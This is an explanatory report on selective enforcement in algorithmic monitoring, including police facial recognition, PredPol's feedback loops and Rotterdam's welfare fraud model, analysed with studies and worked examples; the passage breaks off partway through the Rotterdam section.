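# Selective enforcement as a failure of AI monitoring

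## What selective enforcement by a monitoring system means

Selective enforcement means applying a general rule unevenly, for reasons unrelated to who broke it or how seriously. The term comes from law, where it usually refers to police officers, prosecutors or regulators using their discretion against some people and sparing others. According to *Remedying Selective Enforcement* (Rubinstein, 2025), the US Supreme Court forbids police to enforce the law selectively on grounds such as race, but defendants almost never prove that it happened.

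In this report, a monitoring system is the whole chain that observes people or AI agents, scores them, flags some of them, reviews the flags and imposes consequences. AI agents are AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as code and the web. Most monitoring systems mix machines and people. For example, a model may choose which tax returns to examine, a clerk may open the files and another person may set the penalty. Any of them can treat two similar cases differently.

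### Inaccuracy and real differences in risk

Selective enforcement is different from inaccuracy. A speed camera that misses half of all speeding cars, whoever drives them, is inaccurate but treats all drivers alike. A council that installs a flawless camera in only one district, where speeding is no more common than elsewhere, enforces the limit selectively.

The two faults overlap when errors fall more often on one group. British police use software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database. That overall accuracy is excellent, but it doesn't show how errors differ between groups. The news site DIGIT reported that, in the same tests, the rate of wrong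 matches was 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects.

Selective enforcement also differs from targeting based on real differences in risk. No agency can inspect everything, and few people object when inspectors go first to the factories most likely to leak. Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a trial tool at the US Environmental Protection Agency that chose which facilities to inspect under a federal waste law and improved detection of violations by 47%. Factories that the tool ranks high get more visits because violations are more likely there.

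People dispute where risk targeting ends, partly because estimates of risk usually come from earlier enforcement. Karanicolas points out that these tools necessarily rely on historical data. If inspectors spent ten years visiting the same few plants, the files will show violations at those plants and nothing elsewhere, and a model trained on the files will send the inspectors back. (Predictive policing is the best-known case of this feedback loop.)

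Even a true difference in risk does not settle the argument. In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) imagine two systems for dispatching police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses footage from cameras spread evenly across the city to respond to reported violent crimes. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents suffer more of the mistaken stops. In their account, conservatives will answer that both systems follow crime and that the uneven errors are an unfortunate by-product. Progressives will reply that crime clusters where it does because of segregation and disinvestment.

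Loi and colleagues propose a test that asks whether the evidence would still point to crime in a society without those injustices. Footage of an offence would pass. Past crime figures from a segregated neighbourhood mostly would not, but figures from a busy station would, because pickpockets would work in crowds there too. They ask for more caution before police act punitively on evidence that fails the test. This explains why the two systems strike many people differently. But applying the test requires judging what crime would look like in a society that nobody has observed, and people who disagree about the causes of crime will probably disagree about the result.

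Under American law, by contrast, an officer may not stop someone because of a belief that people of that race offend more, Rubinstein notes, so race cannot be a ground for suspicion. But the doctrine also requires intent. *Beyond Intent*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, states the rule that harm well-meaning people cause unintentionally gives no legal claim. This leaves wide room for proxies, which are permitted variables that carry information about a protected one, as neighbourhood often does about race. A model that uses a proxy can reproduce a racial pattern without anyone intending it.

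Researchers can measure how much of a difference in enforcement risk accounts for when they have independent evidence of violations. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) did this for speeding in ten US cities in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*. They used data on about 25 million trips to measure the share of driving time in each police beat spent at least 15 km/h over the limit, and compared this with nearly 800,000 speeding stops. Speeding was almost unrelated to the racial make-up of a neighbourhood (the correlation was 0.04). Police stopped more drivers where more people sped, which is risk targeting. But after adjustment for driving behaviour, a beat with 75% non-white residents still had about 20% more stops than a beat with 75% white residents.

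That average combines cities with opposite patterns, since enforcement leaned towards non-White neighbourhoods in Mesa, Arizona, and towards White ones in Houston. The comparison also depends on habits having stayed fairly stable, because the driving data come from 2019 and early 2020, while the stops the researchers mapped in Mesa date from 2014 to 2016.

### Five stages at which treatment can diverge

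Treatment can diverge over who is observed, how cases are scored, where the threshold sits, which flags are reviewed, and what follows.

Observation is the first stage of enforcement, and a person the system never observes runs no risk at the later stages. In the ten cities that Cai and colleagues studied, areas with 10% of the residents contained 56% to 76% of the speeding stops. When police concentrate enforcement this tightly, a modest change in where they patrol changes who gets stopped.

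Scoring turns what the system has observed into an estimate of suspicion or risk. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show how this estimate can go wrong when arrests stand in for crimes. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little to do with behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that includes neighbourhood will still score that person as higher risk, because another arrest is more likely there. In their simulations, adding neighbourhood improved predictions of arrests but worsened predictions of offending. The result depends on the assumption that place and behaviour are only weakly linked, which arrest data cannot confirm.

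Scores above a threshold then become flags. Even a single threshold for everybody can have very uneven effects if wrong matches score higher for some groups. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) reported that the national council of British police chiefs raised the score a match needed after learning of the bias in the custody-photograph search. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The figures do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so the loss of useful detection cannot be calculated from them.

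Human review can correct unevenness from earlier stages or add to it. The Home Office stresses that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every possible match from the police database, and that no decision is based on the software alone. Karanicolas is less confident about such arrangements in general, because human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. There is little evidence on the British case. Wilding and Boffey found that police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

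A confirmed flag may lead to a warning, a fine, a prosecution or nothing. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) covers 222,838 Lyft ride-hailing drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial or ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding citation than white drivers traveling at the same speed. The study starts from all driving rather than from stops, so this figure combines officers' decisions to pull a car over with their decisions to write a ticket. The study is therefore strong evidence of unequal treatment at equal speed, though it shows less clearly which decision is responsible.

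### Design and deployment

Enforcement can be uneven by design, because of the variables the system uses, the exemptions its builders wrote in or the thresholds they set. It can also be uneven by deployment, because of where, when and on whom the operator runs the system. An auditor can look for unevenness by design in code, settings and test results. Finding unevenness by deployment takes records of use, because a system can pass every laboratory test and still be used unevenly.

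Police in London use live facial recognition cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and critics object to both the technology and the way it is used. Jake Hurtfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the South East Londoner that the watchlist disproportionately targeted ethnic minorities. If he is right, software that recognised every face equally well would still produce unequal outcomes. The City Hall Greens, political critics of the system, counted 92 of 180 deployments in 2024 in areas where the Black share of residents exceeded the city average. That count is weak evidence by itself, because if about half of London's areas exceed the average, an even spread would also put about half of deployments there.

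Automation can also make enforcement more even. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, suggests in its summary of the Lyft study that speed cameras could enforce less selectively than police officers. That is plausible for the decision to issue a ticket, which would no longer depend on an officer's view of the driver. But somebody still chooses where the cameras go, and Loi and colleagues accept that uneven placement would raise a separate fairness problem.

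Changing a monitoring system's design may not make up for deploying it unevenly. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), a theoretical study, concludes that when one group is under two to four times as much surveillance as another, it can receive more than twenty times as many false alerts. This happens because chance coincidences accumulate with observation. Suppose an alert requires six suspicious coincidences, and an innocent person in the less observed group averages one. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of chance events, about 6 such people in 10,000 will reach six. If observation doubles, so that the average is two, about 166 in 10,000 will. A higher threshold lowers both numbers but does not close the gap, and the study proposes collecting data equally instead. Real systems need not follow this distribution, so the multiples illustrate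 a mechanism and are not forecasts.

### The basic rates and a worked example

Five terms describe how a monitoring system treats a group. Coverage is the share of the group, or of its activity, that the system observes. The flag rate is the share of observed cases that the system marks for checking. The hit rate is the share of checked cases in which the check confirms a violation. A miss is a violation that the system observed but did not flag, and a false alarm is a flag on a case with no violation.

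For example, a system might monitor two groups of 10,000 people, each with 200 violators. It observes 80% of both the violators and the innocent people in group A, and 20% of both in group B. Its detector catches half of the violators it observes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violators | 200 | 200 |
| People observed | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Violators observed | 160 | 40 |
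| Violations recorded | 80 | 20 |
| Misses | 80 | 20 |
| Violators never observed | 40 | 160 |

The two groups behave identically, but the records show 80 violations for group A and 20 for the other group. A reader who had only the records would conclude that group A breaks the rule four times as often. Dividing each count by the number observed corrects this, because 80 out of 8,000 and 20 out of 2,000 are both 1%.

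The division corrects the estimate of how each group behaves, but it doesn't change how unequally the system treats them. The system still catches 40% of all violators in group A and 10% of those in group B. Innocent people are also treated unequally. If the detector flags 1% of the innocent people it observes, group A has about 78 false alarms and group B about 20.

All the unevenness is in coverage, so it does not show up in the flag rate or the hit rate. The flag rate is about 2% in both groups, and if investigators check every flag, about half of the checks in each group confirm a violation. An auditor who relied on the outcome test, which compares hit rates between groups, would find nothing wrong.

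### Selective labels

The records in the example are misleading because they include a violation only if somebody looked for it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which recorded outcomes depend on past decisions about whom to check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains it with a lender he once advised. The lender learned whether applicants would repay only if loan officers had approved them, so nobody could tell whether a model was right to approve someone the officers had refused. The same problem arises with bail, because when a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one finds out whether the defendant would have come to court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as pervasive well beyond criminal justice.

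One response is to calculate a range. D'Amour describes doing this by assuming first that all the unknown cases would have turned out badly, then that all would have turned out well. For group B, the range is too wide to be useful, because the records alone are consistent with anywhere from 20 to nearly 10,000 violators. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only partial answers in the general case, where the person who decides whom to check may know things that aren't in the data. Exact answers require two assumptions: among cases that look alike in the data, the choice of which to check is unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case had some chance of being checked. Ordinary enforcement seldom satisfies both, but checking cases at random can do so by design.

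*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that arrest records are not a random sample even of the violent offences that police know about. This sampling bias can distort an audit as well as the system being audited. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) shows that risk tools can look less biased than they are when evaluators compare people with similar arrest histories, because those people may have offended at quite different rates. The study corrects for this by estimating from national surveys how often a crime leads to an arrest in each group, then dividing recorded arrests by that rate. In the worked example, the same step gives 200 violators in each group (80 / 0.4 and 20 / 0.1).

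Outsiders often can't calculate an enforcement rate because they don't know the total number of violations. Police do not typically record traffic violations on which they take no action, and Cai and colleagues could estimate them only because a private company held the driving data. Operators can also withhold other figures. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the custody-photograph search now uses. Police chiefs had known about the software's bias since September 2024, but the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) records that Britain's data protection regulator learned of it only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

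## Predictive policing: patrols sent where arrests were already recorded

Predictive policing means using past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, or who will be involved, and sending police accordingly. Forecasts of places influence which streets officers watch. The best-known product of this kind is PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles developed and released in 2011. For each shift, it marked 500-foot squares on a map for officers to patrol. It used only the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and had no information about who lived in a square.

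### How PredPol forecast crime

The model comes from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Its designers assumed that crime behaves similarly, so that a burglary makes another one close by more likely for a while. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the expected rate of crime in map cell n at time t as:

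λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

μₙ is the cell's baseline rate. The sum covers every earlier recorded event in the cell, and tᵢ is the time of each event. Each event raises the rate by θω, and this increase decays at the rate ω. θ is the average number of further crimes that the model attributes to one event. For example, if θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary initially adds 0.03 expected crimes a day, and this increase halves about every seven days.

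Both the baseline and the boost depend on police records, so unrecorded crimes add nothing to either. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that PredPol therefore forecast where incidents would be reported or discovered, which may be quite different from where crimes occur.

### The Oakland simulation

The gap between recorded and actual crime is hard to measure because most crimes have no independent local count. Drug use is an exception, since health surveys ask about it. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) used survey data on drug use to test PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland, California.

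Lum and Isaac began with the drug crimes that Oakland police recorded in 2010. Two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. To estimate actual drug use, they built a synthetic population (simulated residents matching the city's demographics) and combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. By this estimate, drug users lived all over Oakland, and their number varied mainly with population density.

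Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have flagged each square of the map. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime in any square the algorithm sent them to, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted squares and those for the other squares kept growing. This run shows what happens if extra patrols find extra crime, but it doesn't measure how much they find, because the 20% was an assumption.

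Oakland's police did not use PredPol at the time, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, so the disparities are in forecasts, not in stops or arrests. The estimate of drug use also assumes that drug crime happens where users live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), the non-profit behind the study, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Street dealing may well be more concentrated than the estimate suggests, but with a 200-fold gap, the estimate could be quite wrong and a large disparity would remain.

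PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told Mic that the company did not forecast drug crime because it "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The company instead used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft.

This reply accepts the study's premise about drug records but denies that it applies to the product. The argument has considerable merit. Victims or witnesses report around 80% of recorded crimes and police on the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). An extra patrol car on a street will therefore not produce many extra burglary reports there.

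But some customers forecast drug offences anyway. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, later examined PredPol's output and found nearly 9,600 such forecasts for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald answered that the company advised police against forecasting drug crime when it set up the software, and that agencies made their own decisions. In Piscataway, the protection he had described depended on advice that the police didn't follow.

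Reports from victims can be skewed too. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Akpinar and colleagues thinned synthetic crime data for Bogotá to match how often victims in each district reported crimes. The models forecast fewer hotspots in districts with low reporting, whatever the real level of crime. The likely harm in those districts is too little policing. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that people report less when they do not regard the police as just and legitimate, so a neighbourhood that distrusts the police could lose patrols it needs. Leaving out drug crime removes one source of over-policing, but it does not make the remaining records an even sample of crime.

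### The feedback loop as an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the feedback loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with the area where it happened. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the area on its label and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, which happens with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate, λ_A or λ_B, a new ball with the same label goes in. The model favours the police by assuming that officers are equally observant everywhere.

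The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime. Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate, λ, and let s be A's current share of the balls. On any day, the chance of a discovery in A is sλ and the chance of one in B is (1 − s)λ. The next ball added is therefore an A ball with probability s, A's current share, so the split has no tendency to move towards the target of one half.

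As a result, early luck and old records permanently affect how patrols are divided. An area's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each kind, every final share is equally likely, so half of all runs end with one area getting more than three quarters of the patrols. If it starts with a long record, the split hardly changes. In the Oakland data, the two areas with the most incidents had 609 and 379. If their crime rates were identical, the first would still keep about 62% of the patrols indefinitely.

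Now suppose the crime rates differ. The chance that the next new ball is an A becomes:

sλ_A / (sλ_A + (1 − s)λ_B)

If λ_A is larger than λ_B, this is greater than s at every split, so A's share keeps growing until A gets all the patrols. The size of the difference affects only how fast this happens. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%. A proportionate split of patrols would be about 48 to 52, but the urn eventually sends every patrol to the area with the higher rate.

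They correct this by ignoring some discoveries. When the officer finds a crime in A, a new A ball is added only with probability 1 − s, which is B's share. When the officer finds a crime in B, a new B ball is added with probability s. The daily chance of adding an A ball is then s × λ_A × (1 − s), and the chance of adding a B ball is (1 − s) × λ_B × s. Both contain the factor s(1 − s), so new balls arrive in the ratio of λ_A to λ_B, however uneven the patrols are at the time.

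Suppose areas A and B each have a crime rate of 10%, and A gets 90% of the patrols. In 1,000 days at that split, the officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of the crimes found in A and 90% of those found in B leaves about nine from each area.

Survey statisticians use the same reasoning when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. The method solves the selective labels problem here because every area has some chance of a patrol, but police must discard most of what they find in the places they patrol most. A department can filter the data before feeding it in, so it needs no access to the software's internals. When Ensign and colleagues did this with PredPol in simulation, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct split, though they remained noisy.

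Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people in both areas call the police no matter where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues show that including these reports reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Their formula can be used to calculate the remaining error, which matters for judging MacDonald's reply. The table gives this error for the two Oakland areas with the most incidents, using the study's estimated rates of drug use as the true crime rates. The last weight is roughly the share of reported crimes that police find on the scene.

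| Data entering the record | Long-run share of patrols for the first area |
|---|---|
| Correct share | 56.7% |
| Discoveries only | 100% |
| Discoveries and residents' reports, weighted equally | about 60% |
| Discoveries weighted 6%, residents' reports 94% | about 57% |

The runaway loop therefore mostly disappears for crimes that victims nearly always report themselves, and MacDonald's reply holds up well on this point. But the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the same rate, and the Bogotá test shows how forecasts go wrong when reporting rates differ.

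Policing can produce feedback loops without predictive software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing PredPol with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes, and found feedback loops in both. PredPol was generally more accurate and more even between Black and white neighbourhoods, but its bias grew faster, which could make it worse over a longer period. In some settings, patrols shifted towards white neighbourhoods. The simulation assumed that Baltimore's records included every crime and that each crime was equally likely to be reported. It can therefore show how a loop develops from those records, but it provides little evidence about any skew already in them.

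### What PredPol actually predicted

Outsiders first saw PredPol's real forecasts in bulk because the company had left them in cloud storage without a password. A page on the Los Angeles police website linked to the storage, and the news site Gizmodo found it. The Markup analysed the files in 2021. They contained 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions, some of them abroad. After checking when each police force had used the software, The Markup kept 5.9 million predictions, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021.

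The analysis matched the predictions to census block groups, which usually have between 600 and 3,000 residents. In 32 of the 38 places, the most heavily targeted 5% of block groups had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 28 places, the least targeted block groups had a larger share of white residents. In 27, low-income households were over-represented in the most targeted areas. The software had no data on race, but location is a proxy for race in a segregated city.

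The pattern was widespread but fairly weak. Across the 38 places, the median correlation between a block group's predictions and its Black population was 0.16, and for its white population it was −0.26. Ten places did not follow the pattern, including Farmers Branch, Texas, where many predictions fell on car parks and shops in affluent white areas.

MacDonald called the data erroneous and incomplete. He said one department had doubled its shifts by mistake and that the files included test reports generated after customers had left. The Markup had already dropped predictions from outside the confirmed dates of use. On the racial pattern, MacDonald said some areas got more patrol boxes because their residents reported more crime.

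The Markup's analysis can't refute that last point, because its only measure of crime was police records. Cai and colleagues had driving data that let them compare speeding with speeding stops. The Markup's analysis establishes which neighbourhoods the software targeted, but not how much of the difference between them was due to selective enforcement.

Fairness and protection may also conflict here. According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders found that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. The researchers could narrow the gap by making the forecasts less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the change because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. That is a serious argument if different groups of victims report crime at similar rates, but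 a much weaker one otherwise.

### The Los Angeles experiment

Unlike The Markup, Brantingham and colleagues had data from a randomised trial with real patrols. Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, as the published version of their paper discloses. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. Whether the boxes came from the algorithm or a police analyst was decided at random, and the officers didn't know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

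The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. The number of arrests inside the boxes did change:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst's map | Arrests in boxes, algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analyst's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
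| North Hollywood (adjusted for fewer algorithm days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests nearly doubled overall in the boxes the algorithm selected for patrol, but did not increase significantly across each division as a whole. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the rise to more accurate targeting, because the algorithm's boxes contained more reported crime and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

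Arrests of one group can rise sharply in particular streets even when the overall racial mix of arrests stays the same. Inside the Southwest boxes, arrests of Black people rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at six. Across the whole division, arrests of Black people fell slightly, from 1,887 to 1,818. The algorithm seems to have moved arrests into the boxes without adding to the total. There were also so few arrests inside the boxes that the test could have missed a moderate shift in the racial mix.

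The Markup compared targeted neighbourhoods with the rest of the same city, while Brantingham and colleagues compared the algorithm with human analysts in the same police divisions, so both can be right. If the analysts were already sending patrols mainly to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would leave the racial mix of arrests unchanged and still target those neighbourhoods far more than others. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their results whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

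Police also do not always patrol where the software predicts crime. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, showed officers responding to less than 2% of the predictions, although The Markup could not tell whether the records were complete. In the departments that released arrest data, The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Because the maps alternated at random, crimes recorded on an algorithm day also entered the history available to the analysts, and any slow drift would probably affect both sets of maps. Semsar and colleagues note that the trial did not look at where patrols concentrated after long use. The trial also used the kinds of input that the urn model predicts will cause the least trouble. Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts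 from arrests or from offences that leave much to officers' discretion.

### After PredPol

Police departments mostly abandoned PredPol because they did not find it useful. According to a Wired report carried by TGN's Newsletter, the Los Angeles police department's inspector general found its effect on crime unclear in 2019, and the city dropped it the next year, citing cost. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup in 2021, 11 had stopped using it. Only the police in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities.

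The company had renamed itself Geolitica by then. In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and negotiated to take over its customers, according to Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas By Acquiring Predictive Policing* (2023). Geolitica was due to close at the end of that year. The EFF, a digital rights group, warned that when such companies bundle their products, a city that buys one may end up using several without meaningful oversight.

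The Markup's *predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) tested 23,631 of the Plainfield predictions from 2018, all for places that police had not patrolled in response. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate under half a percent. The rate was low partly because the crimes were rare. The Markup's *how we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) counts only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period, so even if the same number of predictions had included exactly one correct prediction for each crime, the success rate would have been about 1.4%. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that the software's benefits in Plainfield outweighed its social harms.

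More recent American systems pick out individual drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) cites Associated Press reporting that the US Border Patrol uses AI to search licence-plate records for driving patterns it considers suspicious and flags the vehicles for stops. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who then stop people not suspected of any specific crime. If the results of these stops help select later ones, the urn model applies here too, because drivers who are not stopped add nothing to the record.

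Researchers are also looking for ways to check the underlying records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and examining the outliers. This could direct an auditor to odd records, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records, and it would probably miss a skew that all the similar areas share.

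*AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) reports that legal limits in the United States have not kept pace with police use of AI. In the European Union, the AI Act has since February 2025 prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. A forecast like PredPol's generally falls outside that ban because it scores places rather than people.

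## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Welfare fraud models score individual people, unlike PredPol, which scored places. They use records about benefit recipients to predict whose payments are wrong, and officials then investigate the people with the highest scores. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a model from 2017 to 2021 to score about 30,000 recipients on 315 inputs. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model, its code and its training data, which outsiders very rarely get. Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model and let the same newsroom examine the results.

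The background to both cities' work was a national scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and that the government resigned over it in 2021. Dutch law still permits risk profiles. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the city's privacy review, the country's highest court for welfare cases lets cities concentrate checks on groups where errors are more likely, provided the outcome does not discriminate.

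### How Rotterdam trained its model

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version with the city, which took over development in 2018. They trained it on data about people the city had already investigated, to find patterns that distinguished those who had broken the rules from those who had not.

The project team defined a violation broadly. Its report, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), counts a case as a violation if the city had reclaimed money, ended the benefit or adjusted it. The team left out intent because the records could not always show it. As written, the rule includes adjustments that raised a benefit, although the team's stated target was overpayment.

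A recipient who misread a form therefore got the same label as one who hid a job. Rotterdam says that many violations arise because recipients must immediately report small changes in their finances or living situation, through a process that many do not understand. So weak Dutch language skills could predict the label without predicting dishonesty.

The team also had to make sure the records predated each investigation. In an early version, benefits paid to people who lived in Suriname or Breda looked especially likely to be unlawful. Nobody living outside Rotterdam can claim a benefit from the city, so investigators had almost certainly discovered the true address and entered it afterwards. The team fixed this by reconstructing what the city had known about each person just before the investigation began.

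The final model was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees. Each of its 500 trees assigned a person a number based on up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman or how long they had lived at their address. Each new tree corrected errors in the earlier ones. The model added up the numbers and scaled the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

The 12,707 people in the training data were not a fair sample of recipients. About half had a recorded violation, compared with about 21% of the people whom Rotterdam checked at random. The city had checked some of the people in the data at random, but had investigated others because of anonymous tips or as part of "theme" investigations of a whole category, such as all the men in one postcode. This is another example of the selective labels problem. If tips uncover more violations than random checks, and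 neighbours report women more often than men, a model will associate women with fraud even if both sexes break the rules equally often. Rotterdam declined to explain how it had selected each person, so nobody outside the city knows which groups this affected.

The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless by far the most important input, and younger people got higher scores.

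### From a score to an investigation

Each year officials ranked every recipient by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 to 1,500. Some of these people only had to supply documents such as bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there. Even small errors could lead to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

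The score decided only who was investigated. Gemeente Rotterdam states that the official handling a case did not know whether the model, a random draw or some other method had selected it. This safeguard is useful because an official who knew that someone had a high score might look harder and find more, but it did not protect people whom the model selected on weak grounds. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's court of audit, found that welfare recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their invitation.

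The city had some evidence that the model worked. In a 2017 pilot, about 40% of investigations of high scorers ended with the city stopping the benefit or reclaiming money, compared with 30% in a randomly selected control group. Among high scorers, officials ended 22% of the 151 benefits they investigated, compared with 9% in the control group. The project team estimated that wider use could save about €2 million a year.

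Later internal documents described the model as 50% better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing", which is slightly too harsh given the pilot. But if 21% of recipients have a violation and the model is 50% better than random, only about 32% of the people it selects have a violation, and about two out of three have done nothing wrong.

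### Proxies and caseworkers' opinions

About 20 of the 315 inputs concerned language, such as spoken Dutch and whether the person had met the language requirement that comes with Dutch welfare. Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not included. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which advises the government, considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. Language is an imperfect proxy for origin, since some people born in the Netherlands read poorly and some Western immigrants speak no Dutch. But it is probably a fairly strong proxy among welfare recipients, because 51% of them nationally have a non-Western migration background and only 9% a Western one.

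van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, compiled the importance of selected inputs from a letter that the city's alderman for welfare, Richard Moti, wrote in August 2021. Importance measures how much the model relied on an input relative to age, and not whether the input raised or lowered scores.

| Input | Relative importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
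| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at the birth of her first child | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | Yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |

The city removed sex but kept a mother's age at her first child's birth, which the model could use to identify many of the women. Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone with some knowledge of Dutch welfare history could have predicted the bias from the list of inputs before the city switched the model on. They also note that hardly any inputs described conduct, and that the list lacked obvious ones such as how much benefit a person had received. Reading the list takes little effort and would have caught the use of sex and language, but it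 could not have shown how large their effects were.

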